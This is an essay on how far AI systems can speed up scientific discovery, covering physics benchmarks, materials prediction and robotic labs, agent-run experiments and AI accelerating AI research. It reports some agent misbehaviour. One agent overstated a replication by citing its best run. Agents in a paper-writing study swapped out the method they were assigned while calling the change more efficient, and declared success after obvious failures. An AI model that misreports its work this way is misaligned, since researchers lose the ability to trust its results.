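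In another run, the same model found that the force fell off as 1/*r* at short times and took this to be the whole law. It then measured at even shorter times. At time 0.2 the force still has 95 per cent of its initial strength, and noise can easily hide a 5 per cent drop, so the new data seemed to confirm the wrong law. The model submitted that law after five rounds, with eleven unused.

The hardest worlds contained something the agent couldn't see. In the "dark matter" world, 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones attract the test particles. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had five attempts each, and neither ever proposed invisible particles. GPT-5.5 once invented a trap that pulls everything towards the centre. Opus 4.7 once measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could cause, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. In a world with three kinds of particle,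 two attracting with different strengths and one repelling, all ten attempts assumed a single kind. In two attempts, Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the particles differed, but then discarded the idea as overfitting. The strongest agents also had trouble with a small extra dimension, which makes the force fall off as 1/*r*² nearby but as 1/*r* far away.

In these failures, the agents had the concept they needed but didn't connect it to the data. Every LLM has been trained on text about dark matter, which astronomers proposed for much the same reason, that things moved as if there were more mass than anyone could see. This seems to be a common weakness. Wiemann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues of agents in eight scientific fields, which found that the agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of runs and revised their beliefs because of a contrary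 result in only 26 per cent.

Better predictions also did not always come with better explanations. On the 11 worlds whose details are public, GPT-5.5's predictions were accurate enough in 64 per cent of runs and Opus 4.7's in 45 per cent, but Opus 4.7's explanations were slightly better across all 22 worlds. GPT-5.5's predictions continued to improve after the fourth round, but its explanations hardly did. Wiemann and colleagues think it settles on a formula early and then refines the constants.

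The explanation score may sometimes be too strict. For one world, the designers replaced the Laplacian ∇² in the usual equation for gravity with a fractional power of it. Qwen3.5 submitted a plain inverse-square law that predicted new particles almost perfectly, and the judge gave it 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional operator. But in two dimensions, the power ½ gives exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16, and Qwen3.5's fitted value was 0.17. Qwen3.5 had apparently found the right force and failed because it described the force in ordinary terms. Strict scoring doesn't explain the failures in the dark matter world, where the predictions were wrong too.

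The tested models date from spring 2026 or earlier and ran at default settings, so the pass rates probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do, given how quickly results on FrontierPhysics improved. But an agent could pass every test without having an original idea, because the designers built these worlds from ingredients that physicists already know.

### How similar the models' ideas are

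In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that AI agents are useful assistants, but doubt that they can run research in the natural sciences on their own. One of their reasons is that developers train LLMs to give answers that human raters prefer, which pushes the models towards the consensus. If so, different LLMs should produce similar ideas.

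To test this, they gave 12 LLMs from four companies the full text of 102 papers, 50 on materials and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Every model produced ten hypotheses per paper. An embedding model then turned each hypothesis into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings got vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two hypotheses **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

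similarity = **a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 if they point the same way. The averages were:

| Hypotheses compared | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

So another company's model gave nearly the same kind of idea as the first model asked again. The researchers also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains:

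Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the similarity table, divided by the number of hypotheses. For two hypotheses with a similarity of 0.64, the λᵢ are 0.82 and 0.18, and the score is 1.6. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored 3.6. In biology, the corresponding scores were 2.6 and 3.1.

Bisht and colleagues compared the models with one another but not with people. Ten specialists asked to propose a follow-up to the same paper might agree just as much. Nobody asked the models for unusual ideas, and the 12 models included small ones such as GPT-5 Nano but none of OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest from 2026. The experiment therefore shows that asking several LLMs instead of one adds little variety, but not that LLMs are less original than scientists.

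Bisht and colleagues illustrate why variety matters with the case of Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a five-fold symmetry that the textbooks ruled out for crystals. They expect that a model trained on those textbooks would have rejected the result. Many human experts also rejected it, including Linus Pauling, and Shechtman waited 29 years for his Nobel prize. Bisht and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that AI should be compared with science as a whole, in which rivals check and attack each other's claims. This is their strongest point, because a second LLM that shares the first one's preferences is a poor check on it. Shared preferences also weaken the case for Amodei's millions of copies, since a million systems with the same few ideas would explore much less than a million physicists.

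### Training a model on old text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of originality, which is to train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving such a model the observations of the time and some consistency requirements, and judging it successful if it arrives at principles like Einstein's.

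The cutoff date greatly affects how hard the task is. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into one geometry, and mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. A model trained on this work would have a start on general relativity, though completing the theory would still be an extraordinary achievement. With a cutoff of 1900, the model would also have to discover special relativity.

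Michael Hla has tried the harder version in a project called Machina Mirabilis. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes how he trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. A second version, *GPT-1905*, used about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905. Shalyt and colleagues mention the project but write that no AI has made a discovery based on a new principle.

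We can conclude very little from a failure at this scale, because gpt-oss-20b has six times as many parameters and was trained on modern physics, yet it passed none of the worlds in DiscoverPhysics. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger historical model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. But current LLMs train on trillions of tokens, and far less old text survives in digital form. The historical models also learned from English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in German.

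Later knowledge can also leak into the training data, for instance through a modern preface to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by asking its model about 2,344 historical events. If the model can answer questions about events after 1913, something has leaked. The check works only if the model can answer questions about earlier events, because a model that can't answer any would pass too. It could also easily miss a single sentence about curved space. A subtler leak comes from the experimenters, who know the answer and choose which observations to show the model. In 1911 nobody knew that Mercury's orbit was a better clue than hundreds of other unexplained measurements.

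### The skills said to be missing

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories, which are new solutions, new laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AlphaFold belongs with the new solutions, and formulas for scattering amplitudes belong with the new laws. They know of no AI discovery in the third category, which includes calculus and general relativity.

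They don't think that AI lacks creativity. They point out that an OpenAI model disproved a well-known geometric conjecture by Paul Erdős and that Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to another famous conjecture. They think strange ideas are easy to come up with and the hard part is judging which one deserves years of work. The best physicists judge this by a feeling they seldom write down, so a model has little text to learn it from. This differs from Bisht and colleagues' diagnosis that LLMs have too few unusual ideas, though both could be true.

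Another missing skill, they argue, is building a theory from a principle before there is data to support it. Einstein started from the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, looked for a theory that respected it, and only then turned to observations. Although data hadn't suggested the right theory, it did help him reject an early version. In 1913 he used that version to calculate the unexplained part of Mercury's motion and got 18 arcseconds per century instead of about 43, which he later gave as one of his reasons for abandoning it. This test required working out what a theory implies, which AI systems now do well.

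Shalyt and colleagues also want AI systems that can hold on to an unpopular idea for years, as Einstein did. DiscoverPhysics gives a reason for caution, because persistence was the problem for the agent that kept measuring at ever shorter times. Einstein himself gave up his 1913 equations but kept the principle behind them, and nobody has a method for telling in advance which to keep.

Most scientists never do any of this either. Shalyt and colleagues describe a sense of which ideas to pursue as a rare talent, though one that many top researchers have. Nearly every working physicist would fail Hassabis's test, yet physics advances anyway, mostly through new solutions, better measurements and laws of limited scope. Such work can also be major. AlphaFold, for example, needed no new principle. The lack of an AI Einstein is therefore a poor reason to think AI can't make important discoveries,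 though it is a better reason to doubt that AI will replace the basic laws soon. Physicists like Einstein have been rare, even among many thousands of people trying different things.

Perhaps no such theory is left that is both simple and testable, and people wouldn't find one either. Shalyt and colleagues suggest a way to find out. If AI systems could discover simple laws in invented worlds and rediscover relativity from old text, but still found nothing comparable in the real world, the obstacle would probably lie in physics rather than in the AI systems. They can't yet do the first two reliably, so their failure to find new laws in the real world isn't evidence of how much is left to find.

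## Making new materials and running experiments

The agents in DiscoverPhysics could run an experiment by sending a few numbers to a simulator. In a real laboratory, someone has to mix the powders, align the laser and wait. Materials science is a good field for studying which steps take time, because AI developers have claimed large successes there and chemists have checked some of the claims compound by compound.

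A new material goes through roughly six stages:

1. A person or a program proposes a candidate, meaning a chemical formula and an arrangement of atoms.
2. A calculation estimates whether the candidate is stable or would turn into other compounds.
3. Someone finds a recipe and makes a sample.
4. Measurements, usually with X-rays, establish what the sample is.
5. Further measurements show whether it has useful properties and keeps them.
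6. Engineers work out how to make it reliably and cheaply in bulk.

In 2011 the US government's Materials Genome Initiative said that a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to go from initial research to first use. That includes development, certification and manufacturing, which all come after the first successful sample. AI has had its largest effect on stages 1 and 2.

### Predicting which crystals are stable

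In November 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a system for predicting new crystals. It generated many of its candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, and density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked the promising ones. GNoME then added the DFT results to the network's training data.

A crystal counts as stable in this test if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy:

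*E*(candidate) − *E*(best competing mixture) ≤ 0.

Suppose a compound AB has an energy of −0.47 eV per atom relative to the pure elements. An equal mixture of A₂B (−0.40) and AB₂ (−0.50) contains the same atoms and averages −0.45. AB is then more stable than the mixture by 0.02 eV per atom, and a DFT error of 0.03 eV per atom in the wrong direction would reverse this conclusion.

GNoME found 2.2 million structures that passed this test against previously known compounds. Only about 380,000 of them were still stable when the new structures were also compared with each other. The developers also found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. So the method can find crystals that exist, but we can learn little from these matches about the hundreds of thousands that nobody has tried to make.

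Materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of candidates that were new, credible and useful at once, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). The list also includes no synthesis recipes. A professor on the AI panel at the 2025 conference mentioned earlier said the field is very far from understanding how to make the materials that such generators propose.

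### The A-Lab and the disputed compounds

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tackled stages 3 and 4. Its developers published their results on the same day as GNoME's. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes the sequence:

1. DFT calculations supply target compounds that should be stable.
2. Language models trained on published papers propose recipes.
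3. Robots carry out the recipe, which means mixing powders and heating them in a furnace.
4. Software analyses the product's X-ray pattern.
5. If the recipe fails, another program uses the result to suggest a better one.

The original paper reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. That would be remarkably fast, since a chemist usually needs many attempts to make each compound. The accuracy of the claim depended on step 4.

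X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from layers of atoms a distance *d* apart only at angles θ that satisfy 2*d* sin θ = λ. A powder therefore produces a series of peaks that can help identify the material. No measured patterns existed for compounds that had never been made, so the developers trained their software on patterns simulated from the predicted structures. A second program then adjusted each structure until its calculated pattern fitted the measured one.

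Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues examined each of the products and concluded in 2024 that none was new. Some of the fits were poor, but the most common problem was disorder. In the predicted structures, each element has its own sites in the crystal, but in a real sample two similar metals often share the same sites at random. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

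Ordered and disordered crystals can look very similar in an X-ray pattern. If metals A and B alternate regularly, the crystal has a longer repeating unit, which adds weak extra peaks whose strength is proportional to (*f*_A − *f*_B)², where *f* measures how strongly each metal scatters X-rays. If the metals share sites at random, these peaks disappear. A program that fits the ordered structure to a disordered sample therefore gets all the strong peaks right and is wrong only about the weak peaks that distinguish the two structures.

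Chemists had good reason to expect disorder. When two elements share sites in a crystal equally and at random, the crystal's free energy falls by *kT* ln 2 per shared site, or about 0.06 eV at 1,000 kelvin, a typical furnace temperature. That can easily outweigh a stability margin of 0.02 eV per atom. The DFT calculations left out this effect because they describe a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero.

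Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, replied that a human expert could analyse the X-ray data better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The journal published a correction in 2026. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, the correction keeps 36 of the 40 successes reported from 57 targets and lists the other four as inconclusive. It also narrows "new" to mean new to the platform that made the predictions. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) lists the paper under its changed title, which has "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

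The developers have therefore dropped the claim of discovery but kept the claim that the robots made most of the target compounds, which the critics had partly disputed. Making 36 requested compounds in 17 days with little human help is still a useful result, but a compound's absence from a database is a much weaker standard for novelty than its being unknown to chemists.

The same problem has come up again with MatterGen, a crystal generator from Microsoft. According to the title of a 2026 critique cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset". Identification remains a weak point because an automated pipeline can pass the test at each step and still produce a compound that a specialist would recognise from an old journal.

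### Autonomous laboratories since then

Better results have come from laboratories that measure the property they want. Rainbow, a system at North Carolina State University, makes perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals whose composition partly determines the colour of their glow. Its developers published their results in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Four robotic modules carried out 3,648 syntheses, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, to search for the brightest and purest light at each of six colours. The developers then scaled up production 30-fold.

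Rainbow's task suited automation. The crystals form in liquid, so the robots need no furnace, and an instrument can measure the light they emit soon after mixing. Misidentifying a crystal's structure would also matter less, because the goal was the light. But the system was improving a known family of materials, and it didn't have to show that the crystals would still glow after years of use in a television.

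In biology, a team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a laboratory that proposes and tests ideas about yeast. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* reports the results, which appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. A logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and, combined with new measurements, produced 1,933 hypotheses. An LLM helped turn hypotheses into instructions for the robots. One finding was that aminoadipate partly protects yeast cells from formic acid. People set the boundaries of the research and did some of the physical work. The hypotheses covered 16 amino acids, but the team chose only five of them for experiments.

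It is hard to say how much such tools raise a laboratory's overall output. The best-known estimate, from a 2024 preprint on AI in materials research, can't be relied on because MIT disowned the paper in 2025.

Durability takes longest to measure. Manufacturers commonly test solar panels for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at 85 °C in damp air. Heat speeds up many kinds of decay by a factor of

exp[(*E*ₐ/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

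where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the normal and raised temperatures in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E*ₐ is the energy barrier to the reaction. With a barrier of 0.7 eV, 1,000 hours at 85 °C correspond to about 11 years at 25 °C. If the barrier is really 0.5 eV, they correspond to only 3. For a new material nobody knows the barrier in advance, and a second kind of decay may not respond to heat in the same way. AI can help to interpret such a test, but someone still has to leave some panels outdoors and wait.

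### Handing an experiment to an LLM

Logan Wright's group at Yale studies how laser pulses of different shapes affect a rubidium atom. Claude controls the pulses and collects the data, and people can send it suggestions through a phone app. The News International reported in October 2026 that Claude can do a week's worth of human work in a night. The article doesn't mention any discovery from the set-up or explain how the time saving was measured.

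An LLM can only read and write text, so Wright proposes building experiments in which a computer controls every input and output, then giving the LLM control of that computer. Software has to set the pulse, trigger the laser, read the detector and save the result without any manual steps. It also has to keep the equipment safe when nobody is in the lab.

Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, describe how their laboratory at the University of Maryland does this:

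1. A researcher and the agent agree on an allowed range for every setting, well inside what the hardware can survive.
2. The agent proposes an experiment. A conventional program rejects the proposal if any setting is missing or out of range.
3. The laboratory's existing control software runs the experiment. It exchanges files with the agent, so that either can crash without losing the record.
4. Another program checks the quality of the data and scores the result by a formula that the agent can't change.

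Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) says that connecting laboratory instruments typically takes weeks or months, because most devices don't communicate with each other, and that the company's new standard cuts this to hours or minutes. This is the developer's claim about an early version, and it applies only to devices that software can already control. Someone also has to assemble the apparatus, though robots do this in the laboratory described in MIT Physics' *Robotic lab sets up and runs optics experiments on demand* (2026).

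Machine-learning programs have tuned experiments since at least 2016, when an Australian team used one to make a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas whose atoms share one quantum state. According to Lab Manager, the program learned to do this in under an hour. It adjusted a fixed set of controls towards a fixed goal, whereas an LLM agent can also read the manual, write new analysis code and decide what to test when something looks wrong.

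At QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, four specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a script to recover a laser that loses its frequency. QuEra says the script handled only the failures they had thought of. Claude then experimented on a test laser, including overnight, and worked through hundreds of other failures. This produced ordinary control software that runs without an LLM. It restored the laser in 695 of 700 tests, usually in under six seconds, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, while a specialist needs five to ten minutes. The figures come from QuEra's own tests of one part of its machine on a dedicated bench, and the model came from a partner that wants to sell it. Still, it is easy to verify that a laser has recovered, and engineers decided beforehand what would count as success.

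### What goes wrong in a real laboratory

Reed and colleagues tried agents on six projects. In the one that used live hardware, an agent set up a spectrometer that detects the magnetic signal of hydrogen nuclei in less than a nanolitre of water. The sensor is a diamond with atomic defects whose glow depends on the magnetic field. The agent had the order of the steps and the safety limits, but none of the settings.

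The agent first measured a magnetic field of 20.95 millitesla. Hydrogen nuclei respond at 42.58 megahertz per tesla, so their signal should be near 892 kilohertz. The agent found it at 891.8 kilohertz, 61 minutes into the run. It took the first scored measurement after 3.2 hours, and after 15.5 hours it had measured the frequency to within 0.97 hertz in a ten-minute measurement.

A separate audit then rescored the raw data and rejected the agent's claim to have replicated its record, because 0.97 hertz was the best of ten runs at identical settings and the median was 1.47 hertz. The agent had also stopped adjusting one setting while the results were still improving, and had declared the search complete after 17 hours of a 36-hour budget. The main limit on precision was a slow drift in the apparatus. The agent spent most of its last five hours testing what caused the drift, but the results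 were inconclusive.

Other projects had problems with the scoring formula. One agent searched for sequences of pulses that protect a quantum sensor from disturbance. Its top-scoring sequence cut the error by a factor of about 750 compared with a published one, but the simulation used for scoring gave every atom the same surroundings. When the researchers added modest random variation, as in a real crystal, that sequence did worse than the published one. A lower-scoring sequence did better than the published one in every condition tested. The agent had warned that its top-scoring sequence was fragile, which is encouraging, but it could do so only because the researchers had made it run extra tests.

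People also had to step in. They twice corrected the agent's understanding of the physics in a project to design a microwave device. The pulse search had stalled until someone told the agent to consult the literature, which produced the search's largest single gain.

The six projects come from one laboratory, whose members chose the projects and built the software. Reed and colleagues leave a quantitative assessment for later. Reports from elsewhere are similar. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) describes agents that learned from a human operator how to run a microscope that images surfaces with an extremely sharp tip. The agents adapted to some surprises, but in other cases they failed to identify the underlying problem and needed more information or someone to intervene physically.

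### The bottleneck bound for one spectrometer

Reed and colleagues estimate that setting up the Maryland spectrometer by hand takes about 10 hours of an expert's focused attention. The agent took 3.2 hours, making setup about 3.1 times as fast. Another 12.3 hours of measurements and adjustments after setup led to the best result.

Suppose an expert would have needed the same 12.3 hours for that second part, since a ten-minute run takes ten minutes whoever starts it. The whole job would have taken 22.3 hours by hand, of which the setting up was 45 per cent. The bottleneck bound then gives

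1 / (0.55 + 0.45/3.1) ≈ 1.44.

An agent that set up the instrument instantly would raise this only to about 1.8.

The saving in calendar time is larger, because an expert working eight hours a day would need almost three days, while the agent worked through the night and finished in less than one. Working through the night probably also explains much of the rubidium result. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) suggests that such work may be limited by the lack of an experimentalist who can watch and respond all the time, not by the instrument's running hours. An agent can already remove that limit for small experiments that sit idle whenever the experimentalist goes home.

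Checking the results reduces the time saved. Reed and colleagues found that people had to verify the work in detail in all six projects, and that this checking had generally replaced technical work as the slowest step. If a researcher spent 16 hours (an invented figure) checking the spectrometer run, the total would be 31.5 hours, longer than an expert would take to do the job by hand, checking much of it along the way.

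### Who discovered the enzyme system?

How long a discovery took also depends on when you start counting. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years. The group says it had shared its findings with Claude.

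Both statements could be true. A model can find something in a group's data that the group missed, or it can reorganize what the group told it. To tell which happened here, someone would have to compare what the researchers entered, and when, with what Claude added. Until then, the announcement is poor evidence that an AI system can make a biological discovery without specialists, or that Claude contributed nothing.

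The discovery took at least four years from the group's first experiments, though it may look very fast if counted from Claude's first involvement. It is also hard to decide when to start counting for OpenAI's 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, but the group's earlier work included measurements, which reasoning could not have replaced. Unpublished results are among the most valuable things a specialist can give an AI system because they aren't in its training data. Specialists will share less if they come to think that they lose credit by sharing.

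### How far the slow part can shrink

Better simulation can replace some experiments. The Maryland microwave project tried 313 designs without building any of them. But simulations also take time. The campaign lasted six days, or 144 hours, and used about 140 hours of solver time. If the simulations ran one after another, an agent that needed no time to think would have finished only about four hours sooner. The group still has to build the device and test whether it works.

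Choosing experiments well may help more. Another Maryland agent tested 101 models of how a defect in boron nitride emits light. Two different families of models fitted the existing data almost equally well, and both beat the group's published model. The agent couldn't determine which family was right by further fitting, but the two predict different behaviour at high laser power, so the group knows which measurement to make next. AI programs can also design the apparatus. Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments* describes a September 2026 *Nature* review of AI designs for particle detectors, gravitational-wave detectors and quantum optics. Several matched or beat specialists' designs in simulation, and researchers have built some of them. People still chose the question and the limits, and in 2025 Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But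 They Work* quoted the view that people were "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

The most direct answer is to build more laboratories. At the A-Lab's rate of 36 compounds in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 490 years to make all of GNoME's 380,000 stable candidates, and a hundred would need about five. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025 by Liam Fedus and one of GNoME's developers, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, is taking this approach. In its launch statement, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), the company calls intelligence "necessary, but not sufficient" and autonomous laboratories central to its strategy. It adds that these laboratories would record failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish and which an AI system could learn from.

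Robots in laboratories that run around the clock still need people to look after them, as the title of a *Scientific American* article on these laboratories suggests (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). Adding laboratories shortens the wait for an experiment to start, but not the experiment itself, so a thousand-hour ageing test still takes a thousand hours.

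The biologist Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, makes a related point about Capable, a company that claims to go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system is the AI that designs drugs. Much of the gain in speed came from an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that AI doesn't speed up science. It could equally show that the slow part of the work can be made much faster once somebody has a reason to spend money on it, and a large supply of good candidates from AI is such a reason. Many of the delays he lists, such as the 12 to 18 months between applying for a grant and receiving it, are administrative rather than physical, although an AI system can't remove them.

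Other delays are harder to shorten. Some disease studies in mice produce no meaningful results until the animals are old, and trials of drugs to prevent dementia have to follow people for years. Particle accelerators are the extreme case in physics. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. In between, it had to build and install 1,232 superconducting bending magnets, each about 15 metres long, and collect data for more than two years. Better software could have sped up the design and analysis, but it would have sped up building and installing the magnets much less, and it would not have changed the rate at which a given machine produces Higgs bosons.

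## AI systems doing AI research

Some of the failures described so far may disappear simply because newer models are better, as happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierPhysics. If AI systems took over the work of building their successors, such improvements might come much faster. Whether physics would then speed up too depends on three claims, which people often run together:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
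2. The speed-up sustains itself, so that progress keeps accelerating even without more researchers or more computing power.
3. The resulting systems quickly make breakthroughs in other sciences.

PRBench and FrontierPhysics are relevant to the first claim because they test skills that AI research also needs. The computing power needed to simulate turbulence, the A-Lab's disputed compounds and the years spent building the Large Hadron Collider are relevant to the third claim. AlphaFold and the learned weather models, which were breakthroughs that did not need self-improving AI, are also relevant to the third. None of the physics cases shows whether a speed-up in AI research would sustain itself.

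### How AI research differs from physics

An experiment in AI research usually involves changing the data, the network design or the training procedure, then training a model and scoring it by computer, so agents can run experiments day and night. AI researchers can also adopt any method that raises the score and drop the rest, whereas a physicist who wants the band gap of lead telluride needs that particular number.

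But training runs need processors, which are scarce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

Theory also rarely predicts how a run will turn out. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier runs, predict fairly well how a model's error falls as it gets more data and computing, but not whether a new idea will help. Small trial runs can mislead too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest. Some improvements therefore show their full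 value only in runs that few organisations can afford.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has provided much of the rest.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using its own models as raters |
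| Code merged per day by each contributor at Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level by spring 2026 | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat Anthropic's researchers | 50% for models from 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain of technical workers using AI | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, from workers' own estimates |

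According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, "leads" means that Claude does the work while people supervise only its general direction. The index rose from almost nothing to 26 per cent in five months, but it measures who does the work, not how much faster the work gets done. It would still be 26 per cent if Claude did its share at the same speed as people.

Merged code has a similar problem, since more code needn't mean more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in merged code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. In one simple model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is one third of the work, eight times as much code doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was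 before 2025, although agents may write longer programs for the same job. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. The commentator Theo Jaffee, cited in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, points out that on OpenAI's own data, AI hasn't fully automated even smaller research tasks, so the intern evidently still needs supervision. OpenAI also reported that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

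The laboratories also test models on small pieces of AI research. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small model. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results that the laboratories report for such tests in their safety documents. Recent models generally did better on optimisation problems than people who had between 8 and 40 hours, but they usually failed on complex debugging problems. The same contrast appeared in physics, where agents did well when they had a clear target and badly when they had to find out why a program was wrong.

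People's estimates of their own productivity are a poor substitute for measurement. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Trials can also mislead when some developers and tasks are missing from them. In a METR trial of software developers that began in August 2025, AI tools cut the time for a task by about 4 per cent among newly recruited developers, with a confidence interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger for the developers and tasks missing from the trial because of selection effects.

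### An outside look at Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from a report that METR published on 5 November 2026, which the Indian Express describes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed the company's staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which is about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

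METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. People still ran the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower than METR's. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September. That fell short of evidence for a sustained doubling. The estimate in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes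 models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The speed-up figure is uncertain. METR's broader estimate, which also allows for errors in the method, runs from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate general progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement.

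In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, but the bottleneck bound can reconcile the two figures. If AI made about half of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the total speed-up would be about 1.8, close to METR's figure. Individual researchers could be right about the tasks they give to Claude while the company still has to wait for training runs, meetings and decisions.

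So AI very probably does speed up AI research in at least one leading laboratory, by a factor closer to two than to ten.

### Agents attempting whole projects

The speed-up comes from AI and people working together, and agents working alone have done much worse. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have LLMs take a machine-learning idea from proposal to finished paper. Six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas, planned experiments, judged the results and outlined the paper, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote the code and the text. Trehan and Chopra picked the four ideas after seeking advice from the researchers whose papers had inspired those ideas.

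Three attempts failed. In one, the agent had to combine a particular kind of learned simulator with a planning method. When the program reached its time limit after 1 per cent of the training steps, the agent abandoned the idea it was supposed to test, replacing the planning method with a simpler standard one and describing the change as more efficient. Agents also installed outdated software despite instructions to look for the latest version, lost track of their own settings, and declared success after obvious failures.

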